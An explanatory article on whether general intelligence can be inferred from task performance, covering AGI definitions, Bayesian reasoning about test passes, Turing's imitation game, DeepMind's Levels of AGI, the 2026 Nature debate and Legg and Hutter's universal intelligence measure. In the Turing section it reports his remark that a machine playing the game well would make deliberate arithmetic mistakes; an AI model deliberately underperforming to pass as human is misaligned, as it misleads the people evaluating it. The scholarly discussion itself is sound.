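# Whether general intelligence can be inferred from task performance alone

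## What is being inferred, and from what

General intelligence is whatever ability lets a person or a machine handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that has this ability at about the human level, though definitions vary widely. Nobody can observe the ability itself, but researchers can observe task performance by giving a system problems and scoring its outputs. When a system scores well on many different kinds of problems, some people conclude that it has general intelligence because that would explain the scores, while others accept the scores but reject the conclusion.

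In September 2026, OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived, or might be imminent, with its new model GPT-6 Astra. In the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. People can reach these opposite conclusions from the same record of what the systems do, because they disagree about what can be inferred from it.

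### From scores to an ability

Inferring general intelligence from task performance resembles a driving test, in which an examiner watches a learner drive for forty minutes and concludes that the learner can drive. The ability to drive is what psychologists call a construct, a property that observers infer from behaviour because they cannot see it directly. The route and the marking sheet make up a benchmark, which in AI means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Performance is what the learner did in those forty minutes, and competence is what the learner is able to do, including on other roads and in the rain. Performance can misrepresent competence, since a good driver with a fever may fail the test and a bad driver who has practised only the examiner's route may pass it.

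In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, so one run may understate or overstate what it can do. They also warn of contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. A system that has already seen the solutions can score highly, but that score is weak evidence of general intelligence.

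Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a reasoning test full of long, tangled sentences also measures reading ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites the debate over whether benchmarks for "language understanding" measure language understanding. It argues that intelligence is an even harder case, because the sciences that have studied it in humans for generations have not agreed on what it is.

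The inference also depends on what counts as the system. A modern AI product consists of a model and a harness, the software that controls the model's inputs, memory and tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the harness. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model would be rated more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

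### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that new technology might set off. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge, and usable in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

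Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, arrived at the same phrase independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Legg and his co-authors at DeepMind give the year as 2001.) Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the general ability that psychologists use IQ tests to measure, though he concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. In the book, AGI meant a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve unfamiliar ones. Researchers who shared the aim of building such systems held their own conferences from 2008 and launched a journal in 2009,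 according to Temple University's online guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*.

The term "artificial general intelligence" had two meanings almost from the start. To judge whether a machine qualified, Gubrud would have looked at whether it could take over human jobs, while Goertzel and Pennachin would have looked at whether it could govern itself and learn.

### What would count as evidence

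Definitions have multiplied since, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to ask what evidence would satisfy the people who hold them.

Some define general intelligence by economic output. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles give AGI less weight than the Charter did.

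Others look for broad human-level performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the system's scores across many abilities as evidence.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at unfamiliar tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much knowledge and experience the system needed to achieve it.

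Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation under limited resources, meaning that a system must cope with less knowledge, time and computing power than the problem needs. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) also focuses on adaptation, but counts the settings that a human still has to tune by hand. Kriuk treats a system with no such settings as a stage on the way to AGI.

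Finally, some definitions are based on internal organisation. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as the interplay of a cognitive architecture, a set of skills and a set of values. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which achieves what humans achieve, from human-like intelligence, which does so by comparable processes. Outputs can show that a system achieves what humans achieve, but much of the dispute is about whether they can also show that it uses comparable processes.

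*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of this sort. Two forecasters can expect the same machines in the same year and still give different dates for AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) rates definitions of AGI by how well they would serve a public judge who had to rule on a particular system. It sorts them into five families by the achievement each counts, and adds a sixth position whose holders refuse to set a threshold. The ratings cover whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition treats breadth as essential, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies which humans to compare the system with and at what, and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

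| Family | Achievement | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Beating humans at a chosen set of tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic substitution | Doing most paid work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Capability ontology | A place on a grid of levels, as in DeepMind's Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
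| Psychometric parity | A full human profile of abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| No threshold | None | low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Performance superiority is a weak standard mainly because whoever makes the claim can also choose the tasks and the humans. Aguilera Briones applies the scheme to a familiar argument, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument can succeed as a claim about performance if one accepts the choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, but they require parity across the whole profile of abilities, and the systems they examined in 2025 fell short, notably in storing long-term memories. The familiar argument sounds as though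 it meets this stricter standard, but it meets only the permissive one of outperforming the adult on many tasks.

One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings, and no independent rater has tried to reproduce them. The ratings are more useful for showing where a definition is vague than for deciding which definition is right, and the ratings of actual systems predate the much stronger models of 2026. The sorting is also based on achievement, so it has no row for He and colleagues, who consider an agent's make-up part of general intelligence.

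Even within a family, the word "general" can change meaning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight senses of it in machine learning. A system that performs many predefined tasks is general in one sense, and a system that people could train for any task is general in another. A long list of good scores is direct evidence only of the first kind of generality.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what the inference depends on. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of AI systems have general intelligence, and that a system with general intelligence passes a certain set of tests 90% of the time. If a system passes, how probable is it that the system has general intelligence?

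There is no answer yet, because nothing so far fixes how often a system *without* general intelligence would pass. Imagine 1,000 systems. A hundred have general intelligence, and 90 of those pass. If the other 900 pass 30% of the time, they add 270 passes, so only 90 of the 360 successful systems have general intelligence, which is 25%. If the other 900 pass 1% of the time, they add just 9 passes, and the share is 90 out of 99, or about 91%. In symbols, with G for "has general intelligence":

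P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) / [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

The system and its answers are the same in both cases. The difference between 25% and 91% comes entirely from how easily something other than general intelligence could have produced the pass.

The starting probability matters as well. A sceptic who began at 1% would reach only about 48% after a pass on the stricter battery, so two people who agree about the test can still disagree about the system. The same calculation applies to failures. On the easier battery, a failure cuts the probability from 10% to under 2%. If clumsy instructions or a poor harness would make even a generally intelligent system fail half the time, the same failure cuts the probability only to about 7%.

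Testing a system more broadly helps to the extent that the alternative explanations for its success would fail on different tests. Suppose 10% of systems have general intelligence, and 90% of those pass a given test battery, as do 30% of the rest. A system that passes one battery then has a 25% probability of having general intelligence. If each system's results on three such batteries are independent, passing all three raises the probability to 75%. If instead any system that passes one battery passes all three because of a single cause, such as training data that covers them all, the probability stays at 25%.

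The example simplifies by treating general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. If the example used degrees of intelligence instead, one would compare how probable the scores are at each degree, and would still have to consider what else could produce them.

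### Four views of what else could produce the scores

People who think performance is enough argue that if the tests are broad and new to the system, very little except general intelligence could produce consistently high scores. For them, the only thing left to measure is performance on more kinds of task. Some go further and say that "general intelligence" just means coping with a wide range of tasks. On that view, there is no hidden property to infer from the scores, and the only remaining inference is from performance on the tested tasks to performance on others.

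Chollet and others who want to measure learning think a high score may reflect preparation rather than intelligence. Developers can raise a system's scores by supplying more training data or more built-in knowledge, and the score does not separate what the system worked out from what it already had. They would therefore measure how much experience a system needs to become good at something unfamiliar. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

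The problem, according to He and colleagues, is that skill is only one component of an agent. A system with many skills might complete tasks that other people have set. Their human-level agent also has values, from which it generates its own tasks, and an architecture that selects which skills to use. They would assess skills, values and architecture.

The remaining view concerns mechanism. Two systems might give the same answers, one by working them out and the other by retrieving stored answers, and those who take this possibility seriously want to examine how a system produces its answers. Burnell and colleagues deliberately omit this examination. Their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how, which lets them compare machines of any design with people. However, they must then rule out stored answers through the choice of test alone.

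## The case that performance is enough

People judge one another to be intelligent from what they say and do, without examining their brains. Those who think performance is enough want to judge machines the same way, and they usually begin their argument with the mathematician Alan Turing.

### Turing's oral examination

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask about anything but has only the typed answers to go on, without voices or bodies. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing later remarks that a machine playing the game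 well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Turing would accept winning the imitation game as enough to show that a machine thinks, but he did not consider it necessary. A machine might think so differently from a person that it could not pass for one, just as a person could not pass for a computer.

Later writers borrow an argument from Turing's answer to the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. Anyone who applied the standard consistently could be certain only of their own mind. People avoid arguing about this endlessly by adopting "the polite convention that everyone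 thinks".

A convention is a weak argument by itself, since we may have reasons to extend it to people and not to machines. Turing's better argument draws on the oral examination, or viva voce, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

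A recording can reproduce a sonnet but cannot answer an examiner's questions about it. The examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer, so the replies are hard to prepare in advance. Follow-up questions therefore lower the chance that a system without the ability will pass, which, by Bayes' rule, makes a pass stronger evidence of the ability.

Turing expected that in about fifty years, a machine would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, reports that in a Turing test researchers there ran in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

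Turing's paper was about thinking, though, not general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran points out in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the paper after the title, in a passage about designing the machine. Other people extended the argument.

### Levels of AGI

The most influential extension is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). It keeps Turing's distinction between what a machine can do and whether it thinks, but drops his imitation game because language models had already passed some versions of it and, in practice, it often shows how easy people are to fool.

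"Levels of AGI" reviews nine definitions of AGI and proposes six principles for a good one, starting with "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Under this principle, an AGI would not have to think or understand as humans do, be conscious or have feelings. The paper argues on practical grounds that what a system can do is easier to measure than how it does it, and matters more for its effects on the world. It concedes in a footnote that research into the internal workings of models may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions.

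The other principles are less contentious. A definition should require both breadth and quality of performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones. It should count what a system can do in a demonstration, even if the system has not been deployed. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score, and the definition should set out stages of progress rather than a single endpoint.

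The result is a grid. Performance has six levels, and a system can be either narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Computing with people doing the work, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
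| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were at the Emerging level in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other areas. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI.

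In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) compared these models to ENIAC, the slow but general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. They thought the models had already achieved generality and that generality was the key property. Morris and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that a model which attempts mathematics but is not reliably right is not yet general in the way that matters.

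Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an AI agent that acts by itself. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. On this view, waiting for instructions is no evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

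Morris and colleagues described what a test for AGI would be like, though they did not provide one. Testers would keep adding new tasks. To show that a system was not an AGI at some level, they would only have to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system passed the great majority of tasks, including the new ones, they would assume for practical purposes that it was general, because any undiscovered failures would be too peculiar to matter. This is like Turing's viva, but with many more examiners. Passing would support a prediction that the system will cope with other tasks, but not a conclusion about what goes on inside it.

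They left the pass mark open, saying only that it would probably be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. Critics have found other gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality for AI agents because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the grid offers only "narrow" and "general". Aguilera Briones adds that no procedure governs how the levels might change, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. These gaps could all be fixed without giving up the principle of judging by capabilities, which Burnell and colleagues kept in DeepMind's 2026 sequel.

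### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They concluded that current language models have general intelligence. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and data science.

They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous quotes them as conceding that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think clear cases are enough to work with, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at sums. They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and real depth within them.

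Next they list what general intelligence does not require. By Johnson's account there are four such things:

- perfection, since even experts have gaps and make mistakes in their own subjects;
- universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task;
- similarity to humans, since the human brain is only one way of building a mind;
- superintelligence, since humans do not have it either.

Three of these follow directly from the premise that ordinary people have general intelligence, because any requirement that ordinary people fail must be too strict. Every human meets the requirement of similarity to humans, so Chen and colleagues need a separate reason for dropping it. They also need one for dropping any other requirement that all healthy humans meet and language models might not, such as the ability to learn from a few examples.

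They then argue that we recognise general intelligence in other people by inferring understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without having to "peer inside their heads". No single test is conclusive, but evidence builds up, and they see no reason to treat machines differently.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026. They do not require the third for general intelligence, because very few people reach it.

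The remaining step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever of the possible explanations would best account for the evidence. The clearest statement of this step comes from a critic, the Italian academic Alfredo Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. In Vannacci's reconstruction, the models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different subjects, write working code and carry skills from one field to a distant one. If a person did all that, the argument goes, we would explain it by intelligence, so we should explain it the same way when a model does.

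### How they answer objections

The most important objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. If so, this would explain their scores without general intelligence. But a system that could only recombine old patterns should fail on truly new problems, so success on such problems counts against the objection. How much it counts depends on how new the problems are, which can be hard to establish because a model's training data is so large.

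Most of Chen and colleagues' other answers separate intelligence from things that accompany it in humans. They reject the claim that intelligence needs a body, arguing that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner replies that Hawking did have a body, and that the real worry is whether a mind can do without feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story points out that if the cognitive tasks humans do include controlling their movements, the alien fails Chen and colleagues' original definition. They could fix the definition by leaving out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

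Another objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, and think such an oracle would be intelligent. Perhaps it would, but Conner suggests that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change. The oracle example doesn't rule this out, since an oracle that answers every question well may still be no good at deciding which questions to ask.

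Their weakest answer, I would argue on the critics' behalf, concerns learning.

Children pick up concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who reached it in a year. That is true of chess, but if both masters took up a game that neither had seen, most people would bet on the one who learnt chess quickly. So speed of learning does seem to be evidence about how someone will cope with new tasks, which is a large part of what "general" means.

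They are more persuasive about mistakes. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can at least say roughly where their knowledge ends. This is a fair point, but testers could set that as a task too, and Morris and colleagues already include it among their metacognitive tasks.

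### Evidence of intelligence, or the thing itself?

Several replies accuse Chen and colleagues of conflating separate things. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how we could tell that something has it, and accuses them of begging the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour.

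But inferring intelligence from behaviour doesn't require functionalism. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever without believing that an infection *is* a fever. Chen and colleagues have difficulty making this argument because their opening definition makes general intelligence a matter of doing tasks. If that is all it is, then succeeding at the tasks is general intelligence, and there is nothing left to explain. If it is an underlying ability, they need a different definition, but their argument then becomes relevant to people who think that intelligence is more than behaviour. This second version is more interesting, and it is the one the published replies challenge most.

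### Can anyone reason back from a right answer to its cause?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that general intelligence cannot be inferred from task performance alone. The paper predates the *Nature* comment but criticizes the same kind of reasoning, which holds that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, so a system that passes must have general intelligence. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a pass can have other causes. A candidate who passes an exam may have known the subject or had the answer key, and the pass alone does not show which.

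One of Roitblat's examples shows how two methods can reach the same answer. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares that are left. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one red square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the remaining squares are not evenly split between the colours and the dominoes cannot cover them. Only the person's method carries over immediately to a larger board.

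This is correct as a point about proof, since nobody can *deduce* general intelligence from any number of right answers. But the same is true of every inference from an effect to a cause, including the doctor's. An inference to the best explanation supports only the conclusion that one explanation accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do, and further evidence can separate the rivals. Crumbs on one child's jumper would be evidence about who took the cookies. A much larger chessboard would help distinguish the two methods, because the colour argument would be as quick as before, while trying every arrangement would become hopeless.

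So the logical fallacy does not refute Chen and colleagues, who say themselves that no single test is definitive. Another of Roitblat's arguments does apply to them. We know how engineers built and trained these models, and we know that people do much of the work behind a good score. People choose the training data, the network design, the problems and often the wording of the question. Roitblat thinks the model does only the last small part of the work. Roitblat cites a study that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors using the same model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the model's instructions, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes, so in Roitblat's view the study really compared instructions.

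This rival explanation should be judged by how well it accounts for a model's performance. It does so well when a human has turned a messy problem into a tidy one before the test, but less well when the model has to work out for itself what the problem is. Testers who want to weaken the explanation can set more problems of the second kind.

### Should we treat people and machines alike?

Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this is reasonable because an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including that other people have human brains like our own. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop. But if you learn that people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is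 no longer enough, and it isn't biased to look more closely.

The starting probability can make a large difference. On the easier battery in the Bayes' rule example, a pass raised the probability that a machine has general intelligence from 10% to only 25%. If you are already 99% sure that a person has it, the same pass raises that to 99.7%. Weaker evidence can therefore support a firmer conclusion about a person than about a machine.

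If Maudlin is right, Chen and colleagues can't appeal to fairness, but their argument could still succeed. They could start with less confidence that machines are intelligent and still hold that the evidence from machines is strong enough to make up for it. Maudlin would not accept any amount of output as sufficient, because an enormous table of stored answers, like the one in Ned Block's thought experiment, could in principle produce the same output without intelligence.

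### Does the known mechanism already explain the behaviour?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* published in April, Vannacci (2026) also rejects the comparison with people, but for a more specific reason. Vannacci accepts the inference to intelligence in humans because we have no other explanation of what they do. We do have one for language models, which engineers built and statistically optimised to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour, even if nobody can retrace every step, so anyone who wants to add intelligence must show that the mechanism cannot fully account for what the models do.

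*Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls this kind of reasoning an "architectural debunking argument". Such reasoning is flawed because explanations at different levels need not compete. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, cell by cell, people would conclude that they now knew how human intelligence worked, not that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci's requirement looks impossible for any physical system to meet, since a complete account of the system's mechanism will always explain its behaviour.

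Next-word prediction also explains too little. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet they worked on the same principle as models that win olympiad medals. To explain why one succeeds where another fails, we would need to know what the stronger model has learnt to do, which nobody understands well. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's account that people built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

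*Six misconceptions about large language models* says that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse competence with agency, and that those who dismiss models as mere next-word predictors make the same mistake in reverse.

Vannacci's letter is still partly right, because knowing how a model was produced can suggest a specific alternative explanation for a particular success, such as that the answers were in the training data. An explanation like that can defeat the inference from a given test, but the mere fact that a model predicts text can't.

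### Do the scores show what Chen and colleagues think?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and they put a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen and colleagues confuse success at tasks with intelligence. It makes two separate claims, that current systems perform less well than their scores suggest and that performance would not be enough to show intelligence anyway.

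Critics who doubt that current systems' performance shows general intelligence have plenty of evidence. Developers train models on benchmarks or on data that closely resembles them. Chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. In medical studies, models still answered correctly after researchers removed information essential to the question, which suggests that the models were not using the information the test was about. Their answers also became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

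These are good reasons to distrust a set of exam results, and they weaken the expert tier of the *Nature* comment. But they don't justify giving up on judging by performance, because researchers discovered the problem by changing the questions and observing how the models performed.

The same goes for the main evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues give that behaviour is not enough. In a study they describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a case of different processes producing similar behaviour. But giving a confident verdict and withholding one are different behaviours, and a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating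 would have detected the difference.

They also say that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and check their work. They were judging the systems of early 2026, and models have since become much better at long tasks and difficult mathematics. Their economic evidence includes an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Such evidence is a poor guide to ability, because firms can be slow to use what a system can already do. Morris and colleagues excluded deployment from their definition for a similar reason.

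Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and they appeal to an older definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, under which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But that definition is also based on performance. It requires more variety and robustness than a set of exams can show, and a supporter of the performance view could accept it in full.

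*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses a very similar definition but reaches a conclusion that is more awkward for the three tiers. It predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject. When a student wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that the student has many simpler abilities that nobody tested, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in a machine, so its examiners have to test easy tasks as well as hard ones.

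## Formulas and test batteries that score general intelligence by performance

Anyone who judges machines by performance has to decide which tasks to set and how much each should count. Morris and colleagues left most of these choices to future testers. Other researchers have tried to settle them, either with a formula that covers every task a computer could set or with batteries adapted from the tests psychologists give to people.

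### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turns that definition into an equation. They wanted the equation to apply to any machine, however unlike a person, so they described every task in the same basic terms. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards.

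In one of their examples, an agent guesses in each round whether two coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Chess can be described in the same way, and with a little imagination so can almost any other problem.

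The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
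- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average when simple environments have the most weight.

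An intelligent agent will not always do well. Suppose that in each round a stranger gives you $10 for saying yes and nothing for saying no, but plans to shoot you if you say yes in the thirteenth. Saying yes is the intelligent choice given what you know, and a less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. This is why Legg and Hutter add up results over many environments instead of relying on any one success.

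If only three environments existed, two simple games with complexities of 2 and 3 bits and chess with 10, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A learning program that earned half the reward in each simple game and nothing at chess would score about 0.19, nearly two hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

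The formula ignores how an agent produces its actions. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds. They disagree with Wang, who makes limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

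Nobody can compute this score exactly. Testers could never try all of the infinitely many environments, and, more fundamentally, K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually finish. AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score, is also uncomputable.

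Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If randomness meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Likewise, if general intelligence meant scoring high on a fixed benchmark, a developer could build a system solely for that benchmark.

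### Whose idea of simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A game that takes one line to describe in one language might take a page in another. In Legg and Hutter's formula, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any such machine can run a translator for any other. But the weights are powers of two, so even a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

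Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the action AIXI would take first leads to "hell", where the reward is always zero, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. They prove that one can choose a reference machine that gives this single environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar construction can bring the score of any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

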